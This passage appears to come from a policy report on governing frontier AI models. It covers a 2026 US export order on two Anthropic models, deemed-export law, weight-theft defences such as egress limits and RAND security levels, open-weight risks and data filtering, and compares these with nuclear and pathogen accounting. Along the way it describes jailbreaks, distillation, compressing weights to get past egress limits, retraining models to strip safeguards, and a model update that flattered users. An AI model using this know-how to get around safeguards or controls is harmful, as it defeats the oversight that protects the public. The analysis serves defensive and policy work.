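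The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Exporters can look up the rules for a listed chemical, but outsiders could not read this letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement that act, allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

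The second ground fits the order badly. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the provision concerns a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied to all foreign nationals except lawful US residents. A Canadian accountant therefore needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer. The letter also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

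The reasons for the order remain disputed. Reddie writes that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials, who feared hackers could use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak also affected models that had been on the market for months. Hoefer cites a single-source report that officials also worried about a China-linked group that had used Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

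Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, but left its other models running, because it could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship. A laboratory that holds anthrax bacteria would not have had this difficulty, since the FBI has vetted every person who may work with them. It is easy to write a law that restricts a class of people, but the supplier needs some way to recognise them.

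On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a letter that allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not relax the order for Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI limited the launch of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no order required it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing the customers.

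The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. The commitment on future models went beyond the order, which had named only two models.

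Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that, according to the company, its developers in Canada had immediately lost access to tools on which its business depended. Legion asked a judge to set the order aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. As in the hydrogen bomb and encryption cases, the government gave way before the courts had settled how far its powers went.

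### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

US law defines exports broadly enough to include some conversations. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same room, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, so the dispute over the June order depends largely on whether someone who uses a hosted model receives the technology behind it.

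BIS's earlier statements suggest that a user of Fable does not. In a 2016 rule, the agency explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown also cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software over a network is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

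The treatment of ordinary software supports the same reading. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Deemed export rules cover source code but exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if giving someone an entire working program is not a release, using that program to answer their questions can hardly be one.

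The object-code comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still count as an export. For a user in Toronto, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that it sends no code at all.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer uses one model's answers to train another. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models by querying them systematically. If large numbers of answers can help a rival build a similar model, an export rule that covers the weights but not the answers has an obvious gap. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the law doesn't treat the possibility of reverse engineering as a release of source code, so it shouldn't treat the possibility of distillation as a release of a model.

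The analogy seems right, but it understates the practical problem if laboratories are already distilling models on a large scale. Distillation takes an enormous number of queries, though, so the danger justifies limits on bulk use much better than it justifies a ban on one Canadian programmer asking for help with a bug.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make or use an item on the control list. The user plainly receives the answer, so nobody would need to argue about whether the technology had been released. This approach would treat a model's instructions for building a listed device much like an engineer's email containing them. But it would justify controls on particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter named whole models without saying which listed items they would help anyone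 make. A provider would also have to judge each answer before sending it.

The government might still have won in court. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that courts generally uphold agencies' decisions about exports and that Congress wrote the 2018 act broadly with emerging technology in mind. Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fears. But a worldwide rule for all foreigners is much harder to derive from a provision about military intelligence in particular countries.

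The essay suggests that Fable might fall outside the regulations under the published-information exemption, as widely disseminated software. That is doubtful if publishing software means letting people have a copy, since Anthropic kept the weights. But if using Fable counts as receiving it, Anthropic had arguably already released it to many members of the public. Commerce could answer that Anthropic never gave users unrestricted possession of the model, but that is hard to reconcile with the claim that they received it.

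Sanctions law deals with services more directly. The US Treasury bars suppliers from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But those powers come from a different statute, which protects "informational materials" from control. A court might put a model's answers in that category. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the letter Commerce sent to Anthropic.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. BIS had argued for the bill, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers were enough. The bill had not become law as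 of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Even if the bill passes, it may not settle the Fable question, because it covers remote access to items already subject to the regulations. BIS would still have to show that a hosted model is such an item, and the repeal of entry 4E091 removed the most obvious listing for such a model.

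### Controls that depend on purpose

Export law has one tool that doesn't need a precise description of the item, the catch-all control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces catch-all controls to the early 1990s, when governments worried about widely available goods that were useful in weapons programmes. An ordinary pump may be on no control list, but a US exporter who knows that the buyer will use it to make nerve agent needs a licence to sell it. The same rule covers software and technology. It applies to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to missiles, and a separate provision deals with military intelligence.

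The law defines knowledge broadly. An exporter has it if there is a high probability of a banned use, or if the exporter deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also expects exporters to look into "red flags" before they ship. These are odd features of a transaction that suggest a hidden purpose, such as an ink manufacturer ordering a chemical that no ink contains. If BIS suspects a banned use and the exporter does not, the agency can send an "is informed" notice.

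Another set of rules depends even less on the item, because it restricts what Americans do. A US person may not support a foreign chemical or biological weapons programme, such as by helping with a shipment or performing a service. CSET points out that this applies even if the technology is foreign, open source or already published. An American who used a Chinese open-weight model to help such a programme would break the law even though nobody had exported a model. CSET argues that these rules avoid the prior-restraint problem because they restrict conduct, not publication. In December 2022 Congress extended the power behind these rules to cover support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service.

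Catch-all controls therefore close part of the gap that the published-information exemption leaves. They do not stop a foreigner abroad from misusing a foreign model, and they do not cover activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreigners. If an American uses a model to attack an American hospital, for example, criminal law applies instead.

The main weakness of controls based on end use is that a supplier may not be able to tell what a buyer intends. A chemical company can compare an order with the customer's line of business, and a large quantity or a strange delivery address may be a warning sign. With a model, as with the exploits that security researchers exchange, a defender's request can look the same as an attacker's. A hosting provider sees the requests, but a customer can split a project between several accounts or use another company's model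 for the part that would reveal its purpose.

The rules require knowledge of a particular banned use. A developer that publishes a model's weights probably doesn't have that knowledge, even if it is fairly sure that somebody among a million downloaders will misuse the model.

The legal standard also gives hosting companies a reason not to examine their customers' requests closely, because those that do will find more red flags and may have to refuse more business. The rule against deliberate ignorance is meant to prevent this, but it is less clear how a court would treat a provider that had promised business customers, for ordinary reasons of confidentiality, not to read their prompts. Reddie worries more generally that controls on use turn companies into gatekeepers even though their commercial interests may conflict with the public's.

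Section 744.22, the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited in June 2026, is a control on end use. He used it to restrict all foreign nationals, whatever they wanted the models for, and so lost the precision of a rule based on purpose. A narrower notice could have named suspected organisations and told Anthropic to block any account it could link to them. Users who hid their identity would have got through, but Legion's programmers in Canada could have kept working.

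## Guarding weights against copying, and what remains after a leak

Rules about exporting, hosting or using a model are designed for cases where its developer still decides who gets the weights. The developer loses that control if someone steals a copy of the weights or if the developer publishes them.

If a thief takes 50 kg of thiodiglycol from an ink factory, the factory is 50 kg short and somebody will probably notice. The thief can make only a limited amount of mustard gas from it and must steal again to make more, which gives the police another chance. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has to notice the copying itself, perhaps through an odd login or a burst of network traffic. The thief also never needs to come back, because they can duplicate the stolen weights any number of times.

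A thief who gets only half a file of weights may have nothing useful, whereas half a drum of chemical is half as useful as a full one. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one. A developer that interrupts the transfer may therefore lose very little, and much of the work of guarding weights is making the transfer slow enough to interrupt.

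### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The one-terabyte file from the earlier example contains 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

Security engineers exploit this difference through egress limiting, which restricts how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attack can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. Egress limiting is a developer's closest equivalent to the guarded gate of a chemical plant, where the guard can stop a lorry without knowing which employee is dishonest. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), guidance for protecting models against the most capable states, recommends enforcing the limit in hardware so that it holds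 even when nobody has detected the theft. Anthropic already uses egress limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

A limit only delays a thief, and the developer has to use that time to catch them. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed daily chance of detection. If it is 2%, a thief who needs 93 days has about a 15% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 2.2 hours will almost certainly succeed.

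Compression weakens the limit by shrinking the file. Brown and colleagues estimate that it could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days, although their 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. If compression reduced the 93 days to 12, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 15% to about 78%.

A low egress limit can also restrict service to paying customers. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text model receives about ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A connection of one megabit per second could then carry the answers for about 360,000 people, if they spread their requests evenly over the day. A firm with 360 million such users would need a gigabit per second, and anyone who took over the whole connection could send out the weights in 2.2 hours. Pictures, speech and video need far more capacity than text.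 Egress limits therefore suit a specialised model with few users much better than a popular chatbot.

That may explain part of a disagreement among the 32 security and AI experts whom RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Some thought that limits on output were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought that they would severely harm legitimate use and would not work anyway. Both groups could be right about different models.

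Engineers can lower the limit on outgoing data without cutting customers off. Text usually compresses better than weights do, so a provider can compress its answers and allow less data out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests that the most capable model should answer only very short questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full reply. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends doing data-heavy work inside the protected area and sending out only the results, without the model's intermediate reasoning.

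A developer can check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends that every message leaving a server match a request that came in. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. The company says the prototype is meant to protect the integrity of the model's output, but such checks would also make it harder to disguise stolen data as ordinary answers.

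None of this stops an employee from walking out with the file on a portable drive, and Brown and colleagues leave such insiders out of their calculation. RAND recommends keeping all copies in a small number of monitored systems, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. It also recommends software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them. Some of its experts insisted that only a few tens of people should have access, while others considered such a small number unnecessary or unworkable.

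The size of the weights file still helps protect it, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, whereas a physicist like Klaus Fuchs could carry much of a bomb design in his head. The know-how that goes into training a model is harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

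### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 report, RAND sorted possible thieves by their resources and listed the measures that would probably stop each kind. Companies and governments still use the resulting scale of five security levels.

| Level | Attackers that it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good industry practice throughout the company, and weights in a few monitored systems |
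| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that hinders copying, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use, and eight independent layers |

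RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND calls the scale a rough tool. It is based on which defences experts expect to work, and nobody has tested the upper levels against the attackers they are meant to stop.

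RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls for reaching SL3 that a company could put in place within six to twelve months. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack commentary, gives an outside estimate that the leading AI companies are already at roughly SL3. The companies' own documents are more cautious or harder to compare.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses a scale related to RAND's. For misuse risks, it sets a standard called Security Level 2+, though setting the standard does not show that the company meets it. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the standard means RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

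In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last revised on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it aims for its models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The roadmap does not rate the company's security on RAND's scale. Anthropic expects to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

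The roadmap also shows why the top of the scale is hard to reach. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to find out how much they would slow its staff down, but had done less work on the accompanying physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

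Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry than it promises for itself. Its recommendations name SL4, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. But Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. That is understandable, because SL4 would make a company's work slower and less convenient than its competitors' work. This disadvantage is also a fair argument for requiring such security by law.

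If the outside estimate of SL3 is right, the leading companies could probably stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee but not a determined intelligence service. An intelligence service is also the thief most likely to have the chips needed to run a stolen model.

### Destroying a stockpile and recalling a file

Governments can destroy chemical weapons, given enough time. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its member states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, which contained more than 72,000 tonnes of agent. The United States finished last, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The total excludes anything that states hid, and the OPCW doubted for years that Syria had declared everything. But the agent that inspectors saw destroyed no longer exists, and anyone who wants more has to make it.

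Deleting a file destroys only that copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, in early March, somebody posted the weights online as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but there was no central server to shut down, and the weights kept circulating.

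Meta's arrangement resembled the licensing of chemical buyers, but the leak shows why licensing is riskier for files. A dishonest chemical buyer can pass on only the amount the seller delivered. Each researcher Meta approved received the entire model and could copy it for anyone, so one dishonest recipient was enough to make it public.

RAND counts LLaMA as one of two possible cases by early 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The other involved Mistral, a French developer whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's models. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a file. Brown and colleagues tested watermarks in weights and found that they take few resources and are reasonably robust. A watermark can't retrieve a leaked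 copy, but it can help a developer prove where the copy came from and perhaps which customer leaked it.

Developers now publish much stronger models on purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The number of users could be lower, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, or higher, because people can pass on copies that Hugging Face doesn't count. Either way, the model has spread too widely to be recalled in practice.

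### A hoarded copy and a published one

A stolen model may never become public. An intelligence service that steals one has good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing the weights would give its rivals the same capability and alert the developer to the theft. A gang might prefer to sell access, while someone with a grudge against the developer might post the weights for anyone to download.

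A hoarded copy gives only a few people access to the model, though they may be skilled and well funded. The developer may never discover the theft, and its safeguards offer little protection because anyone with access to the weights can remove most of them (Google DeepMind, 2025). If a government discovers the theft, it can arrest the thief or demand that a foreign state delete the file, but it can't reliably check that no other copy exists. OPCW inspectors face a similar problem with hidden drums of chemicals, but a drum is harder to hide than a file, and its contents can't be copied.

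After a public leak, everyone, including the developer, at least knows what has happened. But the leak gives the model to people who could never have stolen it, and they can share altered versions. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

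If one foreign state has secretly stolen a model's weights, it still makes sense for the provider to screen its customers, because the ordinary criminals among them do not have the weights. If the weights are public, screening only stops criminals who find it easier to use the hosted version. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is publicly available.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

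A provider that holds the only copies of a model can withdraw it more completely than a chemical company can withdraw a product. The chemical company can refuse to send more drums to a suspicious customer, but somebody has to trace and collect the drums already delivered. The provider can switch off a hosted model for every user worldwide within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

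A developer that keeps its weights private can also replace the model with a safer one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released and could not have taken back if the model had a similar fault.

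Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a corrected version of an open-weight model works only if the people running the model choose to install it. Someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old version. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models, so this criticism does not come only from firms that sell hosted access.

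Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't affect answers that users have already saved, models that rivals have distilled from those answers, or stolen weights. Being able to withdraw a model also tempts providers to release it early and fix it later, which is sensible if the fault is flattery but dangerous if the model helps people make pathogens. Still, this ability is an advantage that comparisons with physical materials often leave out. It makes a model easier to control than a chemical until the weights leak, after which the model is harder to control.

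### What a developer can do before release

Developers have to apply almost all useful controls on an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should therefore withhold an open-weight model at a lower level of dangerous capability than it would tolerate in a hosted one, where monitoring and restricted access reduce the risk.

That makes testing especially important, and the tests have to cover what the model can do after someone has tampered with it. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss in August 2025 by retraining the model for dangerous tasks before release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological troubleshooting. Other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI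 concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open-weight models, and went ahead.

OpenAI's decision depended on its rivals' models being nearly as good, which is much less reassuring than a finding that the model is harmless. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. If a company wrongly judges its model safe, it can correct the mistake while it hosts the model itself, but not after it publishes the weights.

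A developer can also try to make the model less dangerous before releasing it. Filters on questions and answers do little for an open-weight model because users can switch them off. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers have also tried "unlearning", or training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but Casper and colleagues report that such knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

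It may be easier never to teach a model dangerous material. Developers can filter it out of the text before the main stage of training, in the hope that anyone who steals or downloads the model will find nothing to uncover. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automatic filters had removed text related to biological threats. It then tested the models on questions that served as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge.

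The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words). Earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, failed against attacks less than a tenth as large.

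According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents. That loss may matter little for a general chatbot but could be serious for a model meant to help biologists.

These results are impressive, but O'Brien and colleagues also found an important gap. When they put the missing information into a filtered model's prompt, the model could use it. Filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject but not its ability to reason about it, so someone who connects the model to a search engine or pastes in a textbook chapter may recover part of what the filter removed. The models were also small by current standards, and biology questions are an imperfect measure of whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

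Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, cite other work in which filtering greatly reduced knowledge related to biological risks. But OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering, so it's hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

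Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because the material that teaches a model to attack software also teaches it to defend software, so a filter that removed one ability would probably remove much of the other.

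Filtering mistakes are also slow to correct. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and then have to start again. Researchers do not know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters, or whether a model could piece together a dangerous capability from documents that each looked harmless.

No known method makes a model tamper-proof. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. That could still be worthwhile, because many would-be attackers will fail if they need a large collection of specialist text and people who know how to train a model on it. But once one person succeeds and posts the altered weights, everyone else can download them without doing that work.

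A developer that is unsure about publishing a model's weights can host the model first and publish them later. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on such staged releases, which let the developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. But the developer will learn only about misuse that people attempt before the weights are published, and a patient attacker has good reason to wait until they can be downloaded.

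## Auditing when there is no stock to count

A developer may claim that nobody has copied its private weights, and a government that relies on this claim will want to check it. Nuclear inspectors check similar claims about plutonium through material accountancy, which compares stocks with records, but this method can't detect a copied file. Even for plutonium, it is less precise than its reputation suggests, so inspectors also rely on other evidence, some of which has an equivalent for AI models.

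### Balancing the books

A nuclear plant's operator keeps separate accounts for areas where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. From time to time, usually once a year, the staff measure the whole stock in an area and work out how much is missing:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A store that opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should have 90 kg left. If staff find only 88 kg, they have 2 kg to explain. A thief may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or somebody may have misread a scale.

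The IAEA judges the result differently for countable items and loose material. In a store of sealed fuel rods, the result should be exactly zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error. The result can also be negative, which means that staff found more material than they expected.

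An operator can also cheat by overstating what it shipped or threw away, putting dummy fuel rods in place of real ones, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements, and the IAEA compares the sender's report of each shipment with the receiver's.

The IAEA sets its goals in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that amount.

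| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These times roughly follow how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The IAEA estimates 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium but only 7 to 10 days for plutonium already in metal form, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the quantities should be about eight times smaller.

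### Why the accounts balance after a copy

When nuclear inspectors audit countable items, they add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments and the closing stock, and hope to get zero. Suppose a developer holds one copy of a model's weights and neither receives nor ships any. The same sum is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. If someone copies the file overnight, an auditor who repeats the sum the next morning still gets zero.

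Counting copies has some limited use. A provider that serves many customers keeps copies on many machines. If its register lists 40 and an auditor finds 41, somebody has to explain the extra copy. This could expose an employee who has hidden a copy on a company server before taking it out of the building. But the auditor can search only machines the company controls, and a thief can compress or encrypt the file so that a search doesn't recognise it. If the thief deletes the hidden copy after copying it elsewhere, the count goes back to 40.

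Auditors would also have much less time. Turning stolen plutonium into bomb parts takes at least days, and usually much longer, while somebody who steals model weights and has chips ready could be running the model the same day. Even if an annual count could reveal the theft, it would come far too late to prevent the first misuse.

Deletion is just as hard to verify. Suppose a customer's licence to hold a one-terabyte model ends, and the customer promises to erase it. An auditor can prove that a particular one-terabyte drive no longer holds the model by filling the drive with random data and reading all of it back, since the drive has no room for both the data and the model. But another drive may still hold a copy, and checking more drives can't prove that the auditor has seen them all. Even the customer might not know about every copy, because backup software makes them automatically.

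The IAEA can stop monitoring nuclear material once it is used up, too diluted to be useful or practically impossible to recover. It can then subtract that amount from the state's total. Nobody can reliably count the copies of a file. A signed statement that the customer has deleted the weights is still useful, because the developer can sue if a copy turns up later, but the auditor can't confirm that it is true.

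### How wrong a plutonium count can be

Plutonium is easiest to count when it sits in sealed containers. At a reprocessing plant, workers chop up used reactor fuel and dissolve it in acid to separate the plutonium. Fuel rods that could be counted become a highly radioactive liquid that flows through tanks and pipes behind thick shielding. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when such a plant checks its measured material against its records, compared with 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 25% at a separate waste store.

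At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. That is only the typical error, and an honest plant will quite often be off by more. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. A thief could take more than that and still escape notice if the measurements happened to err the other way. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if the thief took about 263 kg or more, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

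In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published this kind of calculation for a plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan. According to Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Miller put the smallest reliably detectable loss at 246 kg. The IAEA had already accepted that it couldn't detect a loss of 8 kg at large plants and had set itself an easier target based on what its instruments could do. It later dropped that target too, and Lyman suspected that one effect of doing so was to hide an embarrassing number.

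The nuclear industry was more optimistic. From 1988 to 1992, experts from the IAEA, Euratom (the European safeguards authority) and five countries met in the LASCAR forum on large reprocessing plants. Their main conclusion, as Kurihara reports in *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*, was that a wide range of techniques was available for effective safeguards at such plants. A technique can be useful without detecting the loss of 8 kg within a month, so this conclusion does not directly answer Miller.

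A 1995 report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, *Enhancing the Traditional IAEA Safeguards Regime*, makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The office agreed with Miller that conventional accounting alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year at a large plant. But it pointed out that a thief must also get the plutonium out of the building, past safeguards that do not depend on the annual count. Cameras cover the places where containers move, inspectors check the pipework against the plant's design during construction, and instruments track the liquid from tank to tank.

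More frequent counts would also help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them, so a 1% error amounts to fewer kilograms. Miller calculated that a weekly inventory could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave hardly any time to run the plant. Operators instead estimate how much material is inside the equipment while it is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

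In 2001 the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, said that its near-real-time accounting system was fully operational. Four years later, staff discovered that a broken pipe had leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution over eight months without anyone noticing. The pipe fed one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming material. Several safety instruments were not working, and the plant's accountants were the first to see a sign of trouble. Lyman takes the case as evidence that inspectors could have missed a theft too. It is also evidence that a large enough physical loss eventually shows up in the accounts, which never happens when a file is copied.

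### Pathogens, which copy themselves

Pathogens fall between plutonium and software because they are physical but a thief can grow more from a few cells. If a culture doubled every hour and never ran short of nutrients, one cell would become about 17 million in a day. An auditor who counts vials therefore learns little about how much of the pathogen somebody could have next month.

US rules treat living agents and toxins differently because only living agents can reproduce. For a toxin such as ricin, a laboratory must record the amount it first held and the amount it holds now. For bacteria and viruses, it instead records the containers in long-term storage, along with the strain, its source, and who used it for what purpose. The laboratory must also log everyone who enters the rooms where it keeps the agents. Because the quantity of a living agent means so little, the rules depend much more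 on recording who could have taken some.

An inventory of physical stock is worth keeping, though it is easy to get wrong. In February 2009 the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, suspended most of its research to check its stocks. It found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database, so its records would not have shown if any of them had been taken.

Counting is even less useful for checking whether a state is making biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans pathogens and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no list of permitted amounts and no inspectors. Even if it had inspectors, a state could keep a few vials for vaccine research, pass any count, and grow enough for a weapon after they left.

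This technical problem only partly explains why the convention has no verification system. Its members spent years negotiating one, with declarations and laboratory visits, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The US government argued that the visits would not catch cheats but would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Without checks, though, the Soviet Union had built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the convention.

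In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq could not count bacteria, which multiply, so they traced imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow them. They found that Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use and could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. Proposals to count AI chips also rely on tracking a necessary input that does not multiply.

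### Records an auditor could check instead

Like a pathogen laboratory, an AI developer can record who had a chance to make a copy. It can also keep records of its machines, outgoing data and the programs it ran.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
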